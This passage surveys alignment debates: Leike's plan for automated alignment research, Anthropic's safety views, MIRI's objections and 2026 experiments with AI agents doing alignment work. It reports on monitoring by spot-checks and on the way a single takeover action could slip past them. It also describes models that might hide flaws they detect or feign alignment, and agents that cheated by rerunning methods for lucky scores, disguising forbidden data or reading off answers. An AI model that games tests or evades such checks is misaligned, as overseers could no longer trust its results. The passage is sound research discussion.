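He also discusses his team's measure related to ELK, which compares how well a model can tell good answers from flawed ones with how well it can point out the flaws to people. A large difference would mean the model could detect flaws it wasn't reporting. He was encouraged that the difference was surprisingly small but worried that it didn't shrink as models grew.

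Leike partly agrees with MIRI about generalization. He says developers should try hard not to rely on it, because they are "flying blind" if they don't check what a system does. He wants people to keep supervising AI after release, so that every action has some chance of being checked. He thinks developers could then catch a wrong inner goal as it appeared and retrain the system, provided their scoring was still reliable in the new situation.

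Random checks are much better at catching repeated bad behavior than a single decisive act. If people check 5% of a system's actions, the chance that 100 bad ones all go unnoticed is about 0.6%. A single bad action has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, and if it is a takeover, checking later won't help. Leike says that when stakes are high, a system must avoid unsafe situations before developers have updated it, but he doesn't say how to ensure this.

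Leike doesn't expect an AI to change suddenly in the way Soares describes, but he does consider another route to rapid progress. Most alignment work is ordinary machine-learning research, so an AI that could do it could also make AI more capable, and an intelligence explosion might already have begun by then. He replies that companies will automate this research anyway, and that automation at least lets them move computing power to alignment when alignment falls behind. A company in a race may not do so. Leike had already conceded the risk in a March 2022 post, which *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes. He wrote there that a similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment.

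### Anthropic

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, posted *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* on 14 January 2023, stressing that the views were his own. He wrote that he didn't expect a sharp left turn and that MIRI had asserted its claim by analogy with evolution more than it had argued for it. He found the analogy uninformative because researchers have far more foresight than evolution and can supervise what they train. He had also seen that helpfulness and harmlessness trained with human feedback generalized across subjects at least as well as capabilities did.

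That observation contradicts the asymmetry MIRI claimed, at least for models as capable as those of the time. He offered it as an anecdote and didn't claim it settled what happens in much stronger systems. He also expected developers to be able to stop in time, because test results of partly trained models follow predictable trends as models grow.

In the comments, however, he wrote that he found a 10% chance of doom less credible than a 90% chance, and that he objected only to high confidence. He had helped write a study of language models' behavior, and he agreed with a reader that, with current techniques, larger models showed more concerning behavior on balance. He also guessed that researchers might get two years to work directly on the deadliest problems if they were very lucky, and days or seconds if they weren't.

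Anthropic's official statement, *Core views on AI safety*, appeared on 8 March 2023. It describes three kinds of scenario and what the company would do in each, but doesn't say whether a sharp left turn is likely.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses and work on misuse and social disruption |
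| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Find safe training methods and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence of this and press the world to stop |

Anthropic accepted one of Soares's main points, that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. It therefore said it should act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario unless it has enough evidence that it isn't. The company thought that if a model passed even very hard tests, only interpretability could show whether it was aligned or pretending to be, and it expected this to be very difficult.

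Anthropic also disagreed with MIRI about the value of a written plan. It quoted the saying that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and expected to change course as it learned more from experiments. This approach suits the intermediate scenarios. In a pessimistic one, a company needs to have decided in advance what evidence would make it stop, and Anthropic's 2023 statement gives no such threshold.

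### How much alignment research does AI do in 2026?

OpenAI expanded its plan in July 2023. Leike said in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that a new team aimed to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027, using 20% of the computing power the company had secured. He later moved to Anthropic, where researchers have directly tested the idea of automated alignment research.

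The first test used a small version of the problem of supervising something smarter than yourself. A weak model teaches a strong one, and researchers measure how far the strong one gets beyond its teacher:

gap recovered = (strong model's score after teaching − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing results on a forum, recovered 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics tasks it hadn't been developed on and 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

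In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten faults, including deception and giving in to users' false beliefs, out of small open models. Their methods reduced all ten, including on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on larger models. 28 experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one each time. However, the humans couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' methods also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, though never enough to fail the researchers' check.

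In the experiment most relevant to Leike's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that score directly, and the two models were almost equal in general ability, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could align a system far more capable than itself.

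These agents are less restricted than the assistant Leike described in 2022.

| What Leike thought an AI researcher could do without | What Chen and colleagues' agents had |
|---|---|
| Internet access | Web search, though removing it made no detectable difference in one trial |
| Freedom to run any code | Their own training programs, once a monitor had approved them |
| Lasting memory | A file of earlier attempts and scores, kept between sessions |
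| Much agency | Up to 48 hours of choosing and testing their own methods |

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. Most of the cheating agents reran an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, while others disguised forbidden training data. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. In Anthropic's earlier test, one agent found that it could run the code it was supposed to judge and read off the answer.

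The results support much of Leike's plan. Language models can speed up some alignment research before they can overpower anyone, and people can learn from the agents' cheating. MIRI's objection has not had a comparable test, because a benchmark or an automated audit decides whether a method works in these experiments, and the hard problem, as MIRI describes it, is a system whose good test results can't be trusted. Chen and colleagues say their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and Anthropic says its result doesn't make current models general-purpose alignment scientists.

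The schedule that worried MIRI's reader in 2022 also remains a problem. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training. Faults that appear only after a model has worked independently for days would take much longer to test, so they warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. In his blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak finds that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable, though he notes that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning lied and cheated on tests.

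*Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a reason to keep trying to automate this research even if the attempt is likely to fail. If AI automates capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, safety will probably fall behind. This is a strong argument for automating research that people can check, but a weaker one for research they can't. Anthropic warns that its models' ideas may become an "alien science" that people struggle to verify.
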